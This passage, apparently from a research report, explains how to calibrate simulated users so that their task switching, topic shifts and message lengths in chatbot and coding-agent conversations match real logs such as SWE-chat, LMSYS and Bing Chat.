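L, T and R measure the similarity of the lengths, the task types and the transitions between types. Each is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies the three, so a test scores zero if any of them is zero. The original tasks scored zero because the target contained no single-message sessions.

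| Version of the test | Length | Task types | Transitions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task in three messages | 49.1 | 74.0 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| With questions in random places | 83.9 | 81.5 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| With questions chosen and placed to raise the score | 84.0 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 77.8 |

Most of the improvement came from matching the number of messages. The better length score alone would have raised the total from 59.6 to about 71. Carefully choosing the questions and where to put them added less than one point over random placement.

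Slinko and colleagues then ran four models on the tasks. Delivering a task in three messages roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently change the share of tasks the models solved. Moving the questions around made no consistent difference either. They ran each version three times and did no significance tests, so they could have missed small effects. The added questions also concerned the same code as the task, so the experiment is a weak test of what happens when someone changes the subject entirely.

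The method has other limits as a model of topic shifts. It misses the change of topic when someone fixes one bug and then an unrelated one, because the type stays the same. It also counts a switch when someone asks for a feature and then a review of it, though the topic hasn't changed. The transitions cover only neighbouring messages, and a user who returns to the same bug after asking a question looks the same as one who moves on to a different bug.

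Labelling errors make the transitions less certain. The classifier saw each message without the rest of the conversation, and pairs drawn from three models agreed on only 76.1% of labels on average. If two models that agree are usually both right, and their errors are independent, each model is right about 87% of the time. About one in four transitions would then include at least one wrong label.

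The researchers also applied their labels to three public collections. SpecStory, a collection of sessions that programmers exported and made public, was closest to the JetBrains data but had more planning. In DataClaw, a collection of sessions that users chose to share, people mostly told the agent to run things. In SWE-chat, they mostly asked it to run commands and plan. The share of sessions with at least three user messages ranged from 52% in SpecStory to 70% in SWE-chat. The version with questions in random places scored 77.1 against the JetBrains sessions, but a similar version for 64 of the tasks scored 45.6 against SWE-chat.

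*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these collections with a detailed published description. It contains almost 18,000 sessions, with over 229,000 user messages, from programmers who had agreed to log their work publicly. The most common specific request was to understand existing code, at 18.2% of messages. In sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of its turns, whereas models prompted to simulate users tend to play cheerful ones.

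Baumann and colleagues also used a model to assign each session one user type. "Mind changers", who redirect their goals partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. These percentages don't measure how often users switch tasks, because a session can contain several changes of task and still be assigned another type, such as "expert nitpicker". Other researchers have built simulated users from SWE-chat for two benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-Interact.

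### A procedure for ordinary chatbots

The same approach could work for general chatbot threads, with topic segments in place of message types. It would need these steps.

1. Choose the unit and write down the rule for it, including how to treat digressions and returns. Topic segments suit a study of whether old material interferes with new requests, while task switches suit a study of how well a chatbot follows changing instructions. Slinko and colleagues also recommend recording the product, the kind of user and the dates, because habits change.

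2. Divide real threads into segments and correct the switch rate for the detector's errors. Set aside some people's threads for the final comparison. All of one person's threads should go in the same group, or the simulator could seem accurate because it has learned that person's habits.

3. Estimate what happens after each exchange. The user may continue with the task, switch to another or leave. For threads that continue, calculate the switch rate separately for different positions in the thread and different lengths of the current segment.

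4. Estimate which task follows which, by counting how often each kind of segment comes after each other kind.

5. Estimate how often people return to an earlier task. A return is possible only from the second shift onwards, so the first shift in each thread doesn't belong in the denominator. The simulator must also remember what the user had asked for, so that it can resume the same cover letter and not invent another.

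6. Simulate new threads. A small program can draw each switch from these estimates, while the language model receives only the current task and the conversation so far.

7. Compare the simulated threads with the ones set aside. Check the number of segments, their lengths, the positions of shifts, the order of tasks and the share of returns. The distance between two random halves of the real threads shows how much difference to expect by chance.

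Segment length matters because different habits can produce the same switch rate. Suppose one group of users has a one-in-seven chance of switching tasks after every exchange, while another has a 40% chance after the first exchange on a task and a 10% chance after each later one. Over a long thread, both groups average seven exchanges per segment and have a switch rate of about 14%. But 40% of the second group's segments last a single exchange, compared with 14% of the first group's. A simulator that matched only the overall switch rate would not capture this difference.

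Estimating which task follows which takes a lot of data. Das and colleagues' 49 subjects form 2,401 ordered pairs, and the LMSYS sample has about 4,130 shifts, an average of fewer than two per pair. A researcher could use broader subjects or copy whole sequences of tasks from real threads. Copying sequences also keeps one person's related tasks together, such as looking for a job and then for a flat near it.

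Giving the simulator one task at a time should also help keep it from revealing too much in its first message. Gul and colleagues found that real users revealed about 56% of what they wanted in the first message, compared with 70% to 77% for two prompted models. Given Marta's whole list, such a model might put the letter, the temperature and the formula into one message.

If each segment uses a problem with a known answer, researchers can still check whether the chatbot succeeds. Running the same problem in a fresh thread would then show how much the earlier tasks helped or harmed the chatbot's performance. Real threads would determine when the switches occur, whereas Tack and colleagues used scripted changes of intent.

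### A target for a 20-exchange thread

The earlier switch rates for Bing Chat, the network engineers and LMSYS give three possible targets. A thread of 20 exchanges has 19 places for a topic shift, so

expected segments = 1 + 19 × switch rate

The last two columns assume that a shift is equally likely at every place and independent of the others.

| Source of the rate | Switch rate | Expected segments | Threads with no shift | Distance from a simulator that never switches |
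|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8.6% | 2.6 | 18% | 0.82 |
| Network engineers | 14.2% | 3.7 | 5% | 0.95 |
| LMSYS sample | 21.8% | 5.1 | 1% | 0.99 |

A simulator that never changes topic matches all three logs poorly. One that matched the LMSYS rate perfectly would still match Bing Chat poorly, because the distance between the two logs' distributions of segment counts is 0.60. The choice of source log therefore matters, though part of the difference between the logs may come from the detectors rather than the users.

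A simulator can come close to the average number of topics per thread and still get the distribution wrong. One that covered exactly four topics in every thread would be close to the engineers' average of 3.7, but its distance from their distribution would be 0.76, because only about 24% of their 20-exchange threads would have exactly four segments. It would never produce a thread with one topic or with eight.

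### What calibration cannot fix

A simulator calibrated to a log reproduces the habits in that log, including any that come from the product. If the logged users opened a new chat for each task, the simulator would poorly predict task switching in an app with one permanent chat. A simulator based on people who came to test a model would also poorly predict ordinary use, and conversations from 2023 may not resemble current use.

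People may also behave differently with a new chatbot. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on shopping conversations with nine styles of assistant and tested them with four others. With a very terse assistant, the standard simulator wrote 25.4 words per message, while real people wrote 11.7. A version that updated its state and received the assistant's instructions wrote 11.8. Task switching could also change with the chatbot. If a better chatbot finishes a cover letter in one exchange, the user may move on to another task sooner or leave, and we can't tell which from switch rates in the old log.

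Matching overall statistics doesn't make each conversation believable. Gul and colleagues point out that a simulator could do well on average even if each conversation were either natural but off task, or on task but unnatural. They therefore also measure the share of conversations that are both natural and on task. This share was 46.2% for UserLM-2.0, 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0's share fell from 91% with one sub-goal to 13% with seven, so threads with several tasks are likely to be even harder to simulate.

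A faithful sample also contains few rare events. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing these separately when they matter, such as commands that delete files. With a general chatbot, for example, a user might mention a medicine early on, discuss other things for 30 exchanges and then ask whether it is safe to drink alcohol. A calibrated simulator might almost never produce that conversation, so a researcher would have to write it and report the result separately.
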